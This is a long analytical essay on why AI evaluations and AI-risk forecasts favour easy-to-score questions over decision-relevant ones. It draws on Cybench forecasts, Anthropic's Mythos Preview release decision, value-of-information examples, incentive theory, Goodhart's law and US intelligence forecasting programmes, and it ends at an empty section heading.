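# Why AI evaluations and risk forecasts favour easy-to-score questions over decision-relevant ones

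## Easy-to-score questions and decision-relevant questions

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. An AI-risk forecast gives the probability that some event involving AI will happen by a stated date. Companies rely on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and governments and funders use both evaluations and forecasts when they write rules or allocate funding. A question is decision-relevant if some possible answer to it would change what a named decision-maker does. Many of the questions that testers and forecasters choose are easy to score, meaning that anyone can check the answer soon and without dispute. A question can be both decision-relevant and easy to score, but often it is only one of these.

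One risk is that AI models will help people break into computer systems. In a survey open from November 2024 to January 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The best score that the organisers knew of at the time was 35%, and the median forecast was 62%. The actual best score was 82%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of the survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities.

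In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to decide whether its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It restricted access, giving priority to partners who would use the model to secure their own software. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model, with little human steering, had found flaws in real programs that their makers did not know about, and in many cases had turned them into working attacks. The model also solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic said of this perfect score that the benchmark is "no longer sufficiently informative".

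So a forecaster could have predicted the Cybench number exactly and still have had little to tell Anthropic about the release. Outsiders who compared models by their scores had a similar difficulty. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were near saturation, where leading models all score too high for the benchmark to separate them. As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out, a reader of those scores could easily have missed how much better Mythos Preview was at developing attacks. The Cybench question was still a reasonable one in 2024, and the rise from 35% to 82% within about a year was real evidence that hacking ability was growing fast.

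### How forecasts and benchmarks get their scores

To score a forecast, the organisers first need resolution criteria, the written rules that settle whether the event happened. Writing them takes more care than one might expect. Binksmith and colleagues tied their question to Cybench's 40 puzzles as first published in August 2024, in case its makers later changed the set. A prediction-market version of the question, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, adds that an AI system counts only if it has no unfair advantage over the human competitors, such as having many answers graded automatically when the humans can't. On a companion question about a coding benchmark, Binksmith and colleagues refused to count a score of 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model, because it was the best of five attempts and a working programmer has no marking scheme to show which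 attempt is best.

The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecast on a yes-or-no question once the outcome is known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. (Some researchers add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.) The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming certainty.

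A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from grade-school mathematics, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with the stored one. Exact match is the most common metric in the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. It is attractive because a computer can apply it instantly and the score doesn't depend on a grader's judgement.

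People can dispute the inference from the task to the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers or users say it measures. This is a concern because most tests use a proxy, something measured in place of the thing of interest because it is easier to measure. Cybench is a proxy for the ability to attack real systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) borrows a condition from the theory of surrogate endpoints, the stand-in measures used in clinical trials: a proxy supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. Cybench scores may well have tracked real hacking ability among the models of 2024, when scores had plenty of room to differ, but they cannot predict differences among models that all solve nearly every puzzle.

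More realistic tests are usually still proxies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos Preview on simulated networks where the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. The institute therefore said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Benchmark scores can err in either direction. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train towards, so a high score may overstate what a model can do elsewhere. A score may also be too low, because an agent that could do the job may fail when it runs into a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it can query a website.

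### The rigor-relevance trade-off

The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a "rigor-relevance trade-off" between questions that organisers can score strictly and questions that policymakers care about. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses this trade-off for threats to human survival. The questions most relevant to policy may take decades to score strictly, and by then it may be too late to act. Questions about the next year or two resolve quickly, but their relevance to the long-run danger is debatable. The paper proposes a portfolio of questions, some easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance, and others plainly relevant but hard to resolve.

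Karger and colleagues also give an extreme example of rigor without relevance, the question of whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. Nobody will dispute the answer, but in their illustration the chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 is 15% whether the team wins or loses. They then replace baseball with the question of whether AI will score above 70% on a certain programming benchmark by 2030. The chance of such growth is now 45% if it does and 10% if it does not. The numbers are invented, but the informative question in this pair is itself a benchmark question, so a question can be both easy to score and informative. Ease of scoring becomes a problem when it is the main reason for asking a question.

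Questions closer to a decision tend to be harder to score, as the 2025 survey illustrates. OpenAI then rated its models on four kinds of risk, and a rating of High or Critical meant that a released model should come with measures to reduce the risk. Binksmith and colleagues asked forecasters whether the ratings would rise during the year. The median forecaster put a 40% chance on a higher persuasion rating, but in April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its rating framework and dropped persuasion from the list of risks, so that forecast can't be scored.

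Evaluators face the same trade-off. Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. App store operators can use this result to prepare for spam submissions from agents. But benchmarks are still better for ranking models. The app test was a single task that would be hard for anyone else to reproduce exactly, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this sort cannot cleanly rank models.

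### What a test is worth to a decision

Decision theory gives a way to put relevance into numbers. The value of information is how much better one can expect a decision to turn out if one answers a question first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the reduction in expected loss when a decision-maker uses the information as well as possible. (Some forecasting research uses the same name for an expected change in belief, which is a different quantity except in special cases.)

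Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 units, and releasing a safe one would cause none. Delay would cause a loss of 5 units in either case. The expected loss from release is 10% of 100, or 10 units, so a company without a test should delay. Release becomes the better choice only if the chance of danger falls below 5%, because 5% of 100 equals the loss from delay.

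A perfectly scored test of something unconnected to the danger, such as the model's spelling, would be worth 0 to this company. The chance of danger would be 10% both before and after the result, so the company would delay whatever the score. Better scoring would not help, because the question has no bearing on the choice.

A noisy test of the danger itself does much better. Let it have a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it gives a warning for 80% of dangerous models, and a specificity of 80%, which means that it passes 80% of safe ones. Picture 1,000 models in the company's position, 100 of them dangerous and 900 safe:

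- The test gives a warning for 80 dangerous models and 180 safe ones. The chance of danger after a warning is 80 in 260, about 31%, so the company delays all 260, at a total cost of 1,300.
- It passes 20 dangerous models and 720 safe ones. The chance of danger after a pass is 20 in 740, about 2.7%, so the company releases all 740. The 20 dangerous ones cost 2,000.

The total loss is 3,300, or 3.3 per model. Without the test, the loss was 5 per model, so the test reduces it by 1.7 per model, even though it is wrong about one model in five.

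If both figures are only 60%, 580 of the 1,000 models pass, and 40 of these are dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 6.9%, and a warning raises it to about 14%. These results should change the company's estimate of the risk, but they don't help it decide. Even 6.9% is above the 5% threshold, so the company delays after either result and the test is worth 0. If the company took a pass at face value and released the model, its expected cost would be 6.1, which is worse than with no test.

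Allenbrand (2026), in *DECIDE-Lab*, proves in general that a medical laboratory test has positive value, even before subtracting its price, only if at least one possible result changes the action. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* likewise advises clinicians to run the rapid test only if its result may change the final decision. The same test can therefore be valuable in one situation and worthless in another. If the company had started from a 1% chance of danger, it would release the model whatever the 80% test showed, and if it had started from a 30% chance, it would delay whatever the test showed.

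Whether a question is decision-relevant also depends on the options available to the decision-maker. The example so far leaves out restricted access, which Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview. If restricted access has a cost of 2 when the model is safe and 35 when it is dangerous, its expected cost without a test is 5.3, and the company still prefers delay. After a pass on the 60% test, that expected cost falls to about 4.3, and restricted access becomes the best choice. The test, which was worthless without this option, is now worth about 0.4.

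Sometimes the decision-maker cannot act on a test's results. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a firm that keeps testing an AI agent already in use. If the firm has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the testing has no value, however large the sample. Tests can also inform smaller decisions than whether to launch. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a debugging test that helps developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent. That may be a good reason to run the test even if the weakness would never delay a launch.

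Real companies do not know that the chance is 10% or the damage 100. *Information Systems in Management Science* calls the value of information straightforward to define but extremely difficult, if not impossible, to apply to real situations. That seems right about the full calculation. The difficulty matters less for the simpler check of whether any result would change what anyone does, which often requires only a rough idea of the threshold for a different decision.

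### Why scoring still matters

A question can bear directly on a decision and still be so vague that no answer can be proved wrong. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. Forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed can also say that the event almost happened or that it will still happen. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for a study published in 2005, and found that the experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. He could establish this only because they had given probabilities.

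Developers have similar latitude when they word their own risk thresholds loosely. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy covers models that can "significantly help" capable groups make biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but conceded in the same document that, on a very literal reading, this model and many others already give such groups "significant help" by making them more productive in general. It said that this reading missed the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about what it meant, and it was open about the problem, but a loosely worded threshold still lets the developer decide what it means after seeing the results.

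Forecasters set resolution criteria before the outcome is known, and evaluators can likewise decide in advance how they will use a result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that they state which decisions a result will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as holding back a model or redesigning it. If a developer publishes that statement before the test, outsiders can check whether the developer followed it.

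## How incentives move organisations toward what they can measure

Finding a question that bears on a decision takes time, and funders may be unable to tell how well a team has done it. They can much more easily see how many tests the team ran or how accurate its forecasts were. Economists, sociologists and psychologists studied this imbalance in schools, central banks and government agencies long before it became a concern in AI evaluation. Some of their explanations involve badly chosen rewards, while others do not require anyone to be at fault.

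### Pay for one task and neglect of another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over linking teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The two economists built a model in which the opponents can be right.

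In the model, an employer (the "principal") gives a worker (the "agent") more than one task. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task and bears the cost of that effort, while the employer receives the benefit. The employer cannot observe effort directly and has measures, possibly noisy, for only some of the tasks. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The worker chooses the effort levels that maximise pay minus the cost of effort, and the employer sets the rate with that response in mind.

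Suppose a funder supports a team that has 10 units of effort to divide between answering questions the funder can score and finding out which questions matter to a decision. If the team puts m units into the first, measured task and u units into the second, unmeasured one, the value of its work is √(m × u). On a fixed wage the team has no preference between the tasks, so when the funder asks for an even split it agrees, and the value is √(5 × 5) = 5. The funder then offers a bonus for each scored answer. The team finds the two tasks equally hard, but the first now pays more, so it moves all 10 units there. Scored output doubles from 5 to 10, while the value falls from 5 to √(10 × 0) = 0.

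Even a tiny bonus would have this effect, because the team was indifferent before. But most of the loss in value comes late in the shift. A split of 8 and 2 is still worth √16, or 4, so a team that drifts only part of the way loses fairly little. The example also holds total effort at 10. In the model a bonus can raise the total, but 20 units of scored work with no thought given to the decision would still be worth 0.

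Holmstrom and Milgrom model a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without these qualities. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts no effort into the qualities the owner can't measure. The best contract of this form therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk.

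This stark result depends on several assumptions. How burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, so an hour spent on one task makes an hour on the other more burdensome. The worker gets enough satisfaction from the job to do some work without a bonus, and has no preference between the tasks. The unmeasured task is also essential. If the value in the example were m + u, moving all the effort to m would leave the value at 10.

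The result can even reverse when effort on one task makes the other easier. For a worker who does some of both, and leaving risk aside, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, the best rate is 1 when the tasks do not affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), 0.5 when they compete with C₁₂ = 0.5, and 1.5 when they help each other with C₁₂ = −0.5. The tasks may help each other if a team learns how real attackers work while it builds a hacking benchmark, and rewarding the benchmark could then do some good.

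An employer can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that, if two workers carry different workloads, the employer should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the hardest to measure. Similarly, an AI company could pay one group by results to run tests and keep another on salary to choose them. This only works if the tasks can be separated. A factory worker, for example, may always be able to work faster by taking less care.

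Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from business rather than research. Among electronics firms, for instance, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. This fits their theory, in which employees get weaker bonuses than independent contractors, but it doesn't directly show how people choose test questions.

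The model does not by itself explain why distortions last, because its employer foresees the distortion and avoids it by paying a fixed wage. When a distortion lasts, either the employer has misjudged or the rewards come from people the employer does not control, such as journal editors, reporters or customers.

### Rewards and targets that miss their purpose

In a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr collected apparent examples of this mistake. Universities, for instance, hope professors will teach well but reward them mainly for publishing research. Kerr thought one cause was that managers are drawn to simple, countable standards, even in jobs where much of what matters is hard to count. If he is right, urging professors to teach better will change little as long as promotion depends on publications.

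Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that such inconsistency can be sensible, because organisations often need to serve two contradictory goals at once. An AI company that rewards its researchers for benchmark scores may have other staff who look for dangers. An outsider who sees only the rewards can't easily tell whether the company is making such a compromise or committing Kerr's folly.

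Even a well-chosen measure may get worse once people start aiming at it. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many central banks tried to control inflation in the early 1970s by setting a target for the money supply. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

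Goodhart gives two reasons for the collapse. People subject to the target change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set it also want to show success, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. He calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Part of the pattern he saw may have been luck, since a measure chosen for its excellent record has probably benefited from chance and has more room to decline.

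Goodhart's law explains how a useful measure can stop being useful, but not why anyone chose that measure. The effect it describes also differs from saturation, since Cybench could have become saturated even if no developer had trained models to do well on it.

### Numbers as protection, and as exposure

Investors want to know whether a company is financially sound, and its auditors could often give a helpful opinion, but printed accounts generally leave one out. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, gives several reasons. Auditors find it awkward to announce that a client is near bankruptcy, and a favourable opinion that turned out wrong could bring lawsuits. Regulators also pressed for standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in the accounts. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued,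 largely without success, that numbers without interpretation often mislead.

The historian Porter concludes from cases like this that professions distrusted by outsiders give up judgement and retreat to rules and numbers, while close-knit groups whose members trust one another can rely more on unwritten knowledge. The retreat is therefore a sign of weakness, though critics often see a calculating profession as powerful.

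His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law allowed a flood-control project to go ahead only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public competition, then challenged the Corps's figures before Congress. Few of these challenges succeeded, but they made it hard for the Corps to defend its own discretion. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency both wanted to build the same dam. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on the balance of irrigation and flood-control benefits, but the agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory results. They fought openly for more than a decade, and such conflicts pushed the government towards uniform methods.

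The benefit-cost ratio was decision-relevant because the law tied approval to it. Judgement still played a part. *In Numbers We Trust*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Porter's book, describes how the Corps had to protect its reputation for impartiality while respecting the customs of Congress.

In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers describe agencies that respond to criticism in nearly the opposite way. US intelligence agencies were criticised for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for asserting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency criticised for missing a threat can lower its threshold for issuing warnings. It will then miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms, without getting any better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. The false alarms bring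 new criticism, and the agency raises its threshold again. Tetlock and Mellers call this cycle "accountability ping-pong".

An agency in this position has good reason to avoid any record that critics could use against it. Tetlock and Mellers expect it to write estimates that are as informative as it can honestly make them, but also as "open-ended, and nonfalsifiable as it can get away with". They give an invented example of a typical forecast, that North Korea will continue to make threats but might change sharply in either direction. The agency could claim it was correct whether North Korea did nothing new or attacked Seoul.

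Officials have also objected to numerical probabilities on the grounds that numbers would imply too much rigour and that analysts are uncertain. Tetlock and Mellers reject both reasons, because a vague phrase only leaves the reader to guess how uncertain the analyst is. They take more seriously a third objection, that many of the events are unique and have no past frequency to count, but they answer that an agency can still learn from scoring many such forecasts together. Their account of blame is a theory based on psychological and organisational research, and later interviews with intelligence officials provide more direct evidence about it.

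Fear of criticism pushed Porter's engineers towards numbers but seems to push intelligence analysts away from them. The difference may depend on whose judgement the number exposes. An official who follows fixed rules for calculating costs and benefits can say that the rules produced the answer, whereas a Brier score measures how accurate the analyst's own forecasts were. If this is right, a company that fears blame might readily publish a standard benchmark score but still avoid giving a probability that its model will cause serious harm.

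### Searching under the streetlight

The "streetlight effect" is the habit of searching where data are plentiful. It is named after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he dropped them elsewhere, because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online test of the effect, in which participants looked for valuable projects. When the researchers revealed the value of an enticing project, participants earned less and made fewer breakthroughs. The main reason was that participants left the exploring to others (free-riding), so the group produced less new data.

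They also studied the search for genes involved in disease. Diseases with early evidence of a promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases for which early efforts had failed. Early evidence might appear for reasons that also affect later success, so the researchers used the fact that some human genes overlap with those of laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to gather data on them first. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

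Hoelzemann and colleagues' results suggest that early success can keep people near a second-best option even when they would gain from a better one. Similarly, a field whose first benchmark worked well might get stuck near it, whereas a failure would have forced the field to keep looking. This application to AI evaluation is an analogy, because the study did not examine questions that are easy to score.

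### What makes a question easy

A question can be easy in at least three ways. It may take little money and staff time to answer, its answer may be hard to dispute, or it may be politically safe because no likely answer will embarrass the people who asked it. A standard, automatically scored benchmark often has all three advantages, so it is difficult to tell which of them led someone to choose it.

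Other questions are cheap to answer, safe for the organisation or hard to dispute, but not all three. An intelligence agency could score its own forecasts at a small cost relative to its budget, and the arithmetic would be hard to dispute. But Tetlock and Mellers warn that this would be unsafe for the agency, which might look worse than a prediction market or lose credibility by revealing its mistakes. A forecast that an attack "might" happen is cheap and safe to make, but easy to dispute. Safety also depends on the audience, since an organisation that relies on public concern may find an alarming result safer than a dull one.

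The explanations so far stress different meanings of "measurable". The engineers Porter describes needed figures that would survive a challenge, while the analysts Tetlock and Mellers describe need to avoid embarrassment. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model needs a measure to base pay on, though it can be noisy.

### When the useful question is simply harder

The time and money needed to measure outcomes may explain much of the pattern, without any bad incentive. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), most software that helps institutions decide whom to help, for example by predicting which students may drop out, uses models benchmarked for predictive accuracy. Developers can calculate accuracy from past records, but finding out whether the predictions help anyone takes much longer. At Georgia State University,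 a randomised trial of an advising programme that used student data ran for six years before researchers could report that graduation rates had risen by 7 percentage points.

An evaluator who cares only about the decision can have good reason to choose the easy question. Suppose she has twelve months before a company decides whether to release a model. Measured by value of information, a quick test that takes one month is worth 1 unit, and a thorough study that takes all twelve is worth 8. If the quick tests don't overlap, twelve of them are worth 12, and she should run them. If only the first four add anything new, they are worth 4, and the study is better. But if the company then moves its decision forward by a month, the study will finish too late to inform it, and she should run the quick tests instead.

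Organisations have less excuse for skipping a more useful check when it is fairly quick. Many hospitals have used software called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues report that outside researchers found the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. The researchers could check this with existing patient records, so a hospital that adopted the model without such a check could not use the length of a randomised trial as an excuse. The check measured accuracy, though, and finding out whether the alerts saved lives would have taken more work.

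### What each explanation predicts

The explanations often lead to the same drift from decision-relevant questions towards easy-to-score ones, but they differ on what should make it grow or shrink.

- If cost is the cause, the drift should shrink when money, staff or access to data arrives. It should shrink less for questions that are slow rather than expensive, since no budget can make the year 2045 come sooner.
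- If rewards are the cause, as in the multitask model, a bigger budget with the same rewards should change little. The drift should shrink when a funder weakens the reward for scores or gives the choice of questions to separate staff. Kerr's account also implies that a new mission statement will have little effect unless the rewards change with it.
- If Goodhart's law is at work, a measure should track the real outcome well at first and less well after people begin to aim at it. It should also deteriorate more than a similar measure that nobody is aiming at.
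- If Porter is right, evaluators should turn to fixed, standard tests when critics or rivals challenge them, and evaluators with a secure reputation should rely more on judgement.
- If fear of blame is the cause, organisations should avoid questions that expose their own judgement, even when those questions are cheap. They should become more willing to ask them once an honest error no longer brings punishment.
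- If the streetlight effect is the cause, researchers should cluster around existing data even when nobody rewards them for it, especially where the first results looked promising.

Several of these causes can operate at once, and one event may fit more than one of them. A grant for an expensive trial pays for the trial but also rewards the team for running it, so if the team then asks better questions, either the money or the reward could explain the change. Comparing two teams with similar budgets and different rewards would be more informative. It also has to be clear that someone could have answered a better question before the decision was due. If not, the easy question may have been the right choice, whatever the evaluator's motives.

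## US intelligence forecasting: accurate answers that analysts rarely used

Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence agencies sponsored two large systems for forecasting world events. One was Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament for members of the public. The other was a prediction market on a classified network, for government staff and contractors with security clearances. Both produced numerical probabilities on questions with definite answers, so the agencies could check their accuracy. Some evidence suggests that both were more accurate than ordinary intelligence analysis, but analysts almost never cited either.

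### The ACE tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, sponsored ACE. Its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), set the rules. Competing research teams would each recruit hundreds or thousands of forecasters and combine their judgements into one probability per question. The teams could not pay forecasters for accuracy.

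IARPA expected each team to nominate 50 questions at four points in the programme, together with the sources that would settle them. Its programme manager would then assign every team the same set of about 100 questions a year, possibly including some of the nominations. Questions had to concern real events, involve no classified information and look between one month and about a year ahead. Most had yes-or-no answers, and the rest asked for a date or a quantity. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) recalled that the intelligence agencies wrote the questions at first but handed the task to his team in the third year, when a group of political scientists took it on. The Long Now Foundation (2015) puts the total at about 500 questions between 2011 and 2015.

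IARPA set yearly accuracy targets relative to a benchmark, the simple average of forecasts from a separate group of people. A team had to improve on the benchmark by 20% by the end of the first year, 35% by the end of the second, 50% by the end of the third and 50% or more by the end of the fourth. For yes-or-no questions, the measure was in effect the Brier score averaged over the time a question was open, so being right early improved a team's score. If the benchmark group scored 0.20, a 20% improvement meant a score of 0.16 and a 50% improvement meant 0.10.

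The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won a competition among five teams. It beat the benchmark by about 70%, according to a government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. A one-hour online class made its forecasters about 10% more accurate. The project also put people into teams and gave more weight to those with good records. Its algorithm then pushed some combined forecasts closer to 0 or 100%, such as from 70% to 90%. This makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence, because a plain average then understates how much they know between them. Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts.

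IARPA also planned to test whether people could understand the forecasts. The target for test users was an average score of 85% in the second year and 95% in the third, both on interpreting the output and on performing tasks with the software. The call also listed users' opinions of the tool's usefulness as a criterion but set no target for it. None of the programme's metrics measured whether a forecast changed a report or a decision, so a team could meet every target without anyone in government using its forecasts. The omission is understandable for a research agency with a four-year programme.

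### Which decisions the questions could have served

IARPA's call lists six sample questions without attaching a decision to any of them. Some are easy to match with a decision. A Treasury official deciding whether to prepare emergency support could have used the probability that a certain country would default on its debt in 2011. Another question was how fast the eurozone would grow in 2012 if that default happened, and the answer might have helped the official judge how much support to prepare. The question of how many mobile phones would be in use worldwide by the end of 2011 is harder to match with an official's decision.

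The questions forecasters answered varied in the same way. Tetlock and colleagues mention clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe, and the price of Brent crude oil. The United States is bound by treaty to defend Japan, so naval commanders had an obvious use for a warning of a clash. An embassy in Zimbabwe could have used the leadership forecast to decide which politicians to get to know. Energy officials care about the oil price, but they could already consult the futures market, so a tournament forecast would have helped them only if it added information that futures prices lacked.

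The call opens by saying that intelligence agencies often have to forecast "the consequences of possible U.S. actions". Policymakers could use these forecasts most directly, but none of the six sample questions mentions a US action. IARPA did plan to include conditional questions from the second year. One obstacle may be that the United States deliberately separates intelligence from policy choice, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out at Tetlock's 2015 class. He thought there were good reasons for this separation. An analyst who writes a question about what will happen if the president does X comes close to evaluating the president's options.

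Precise wording could also move a question away from what people wanted to know. One tournament question was whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Tetlock recalls that some forecasters instead answered whether Israel had killed him, and so gave too low a probability. The better forecasters saw that polonium could have got there in several ways. They were right to answer the question as written, but a diplomat would probably have cared more about whether Israel had killed Arafat, which the laboratory result could not settle.

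Tetlock conceded in 2015 that the first tournaments had concentrated on accuracy and had not explicitly rewarded good questions. Policymakers wanted to know about the stability of the eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions, which were too broad for tournament questions. To address this rigor-relevance trade-off, he proposed asking clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one.

### The classified market

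The Intelligence Community Prediction Market also opened in 2010. IARPA launched it with an office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Participants traded contracts on future events, using points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. For example, a contract might pay one point if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 0.60 points would then imply about a 60% chance of a test.

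Administrators posted each question with written resolution criteria. They normally resolved it using major news organisations or at least two independent reports, and could void it if the outcome was too uncertain. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) estimate in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the market drew 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

One of the officials they interviewed estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times during its existence, or once or twice a year. This is one person's recollection, but none of the other interviewees described heavy use, and none knew of any attempt to put the output of ACE's polls into a finished report. The agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material among analysts.

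The market closed because no agency would run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took it over temporarily, then gave it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside a research agency's mandate, and funding ran out in 2020.

### How strong the accuracy evidence is

Samotin and colleagues base their claim that the market beat traditional reports on a comparison of 99 forecasts. Its researchers took these forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, and turned them into market questions. In an example they invented to show the method, a report warns that a country faces a greater risk of widespread violence in the coming year and that one armed group might confront another. The matching question is whether the two groups will clash before 1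 January 2014, with at least 100 deaths in a week and at least ten on each side.

The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so the researchers asked five experienced analysts to read them and estimate the probability each report implied. They measured error as the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, without squaring it as in the Brier score. The average error was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the analysts' estimates. This means the average probability assigned to what actually happened was about 70% for the market and about 58% for the analysts' estimates.

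The market had newer information, because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. If that explained the market's lead, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank. The researchers also asked the readers what each report implied given recent events, which reduced their error only to 0.394. Newer information therefore probably explains some of the gap but not most of it.

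A critic who reanalysed the data found a more serious problem. Readers may have substituted their own opinions when a report was hard to turn into a number. They had to forecast each question themselves before reading the report, and these personal forecasts were strongly correlated (0.52) with their later estimates of what the report implied. The personal forecasts, made by a few analysts working alone, were also about as accurate as the market's, with no statistically significant difference.

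The critic added that market participants could choose their questions and when to forecast, while report writers usually could not. He recommended giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the traditional way. Without such a test, it is hard to attribute the market's lead to the wisdom of crowds.

Readers and authors presumably knew many of the same facts, which is also a more innocent explanation for the correlation. The objection does little to defend the reports, which did not make their authors' beliefs clear even to experienced colleagues. On 83 of the questions, at least two readers estimated what the same report implied, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more.

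The reports still had value that the scores didn't measure. In 37 instances, a reader moved their forecast away from the probability they thought the report implied, and in 32 of these the new forecast was more accurate than their original one. The sample is small, but it suggests that a report's explanations could help readers even when its forecast was wrong.

A second accuracy claim is better known and harder to check. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who had no access to secret information, reportedly beat the classified market by 25 to 30%. Tetlock attributes the figure to a Washington Post column by David Ignatius, who relied on classified sources. The Long Now Foundation restated this as a 30% lead over professional intelligence officers, which is a broader claim because the market was an experimental tool rather than the agencies' normal analysis.

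### Vague forecasts in ordinary reports

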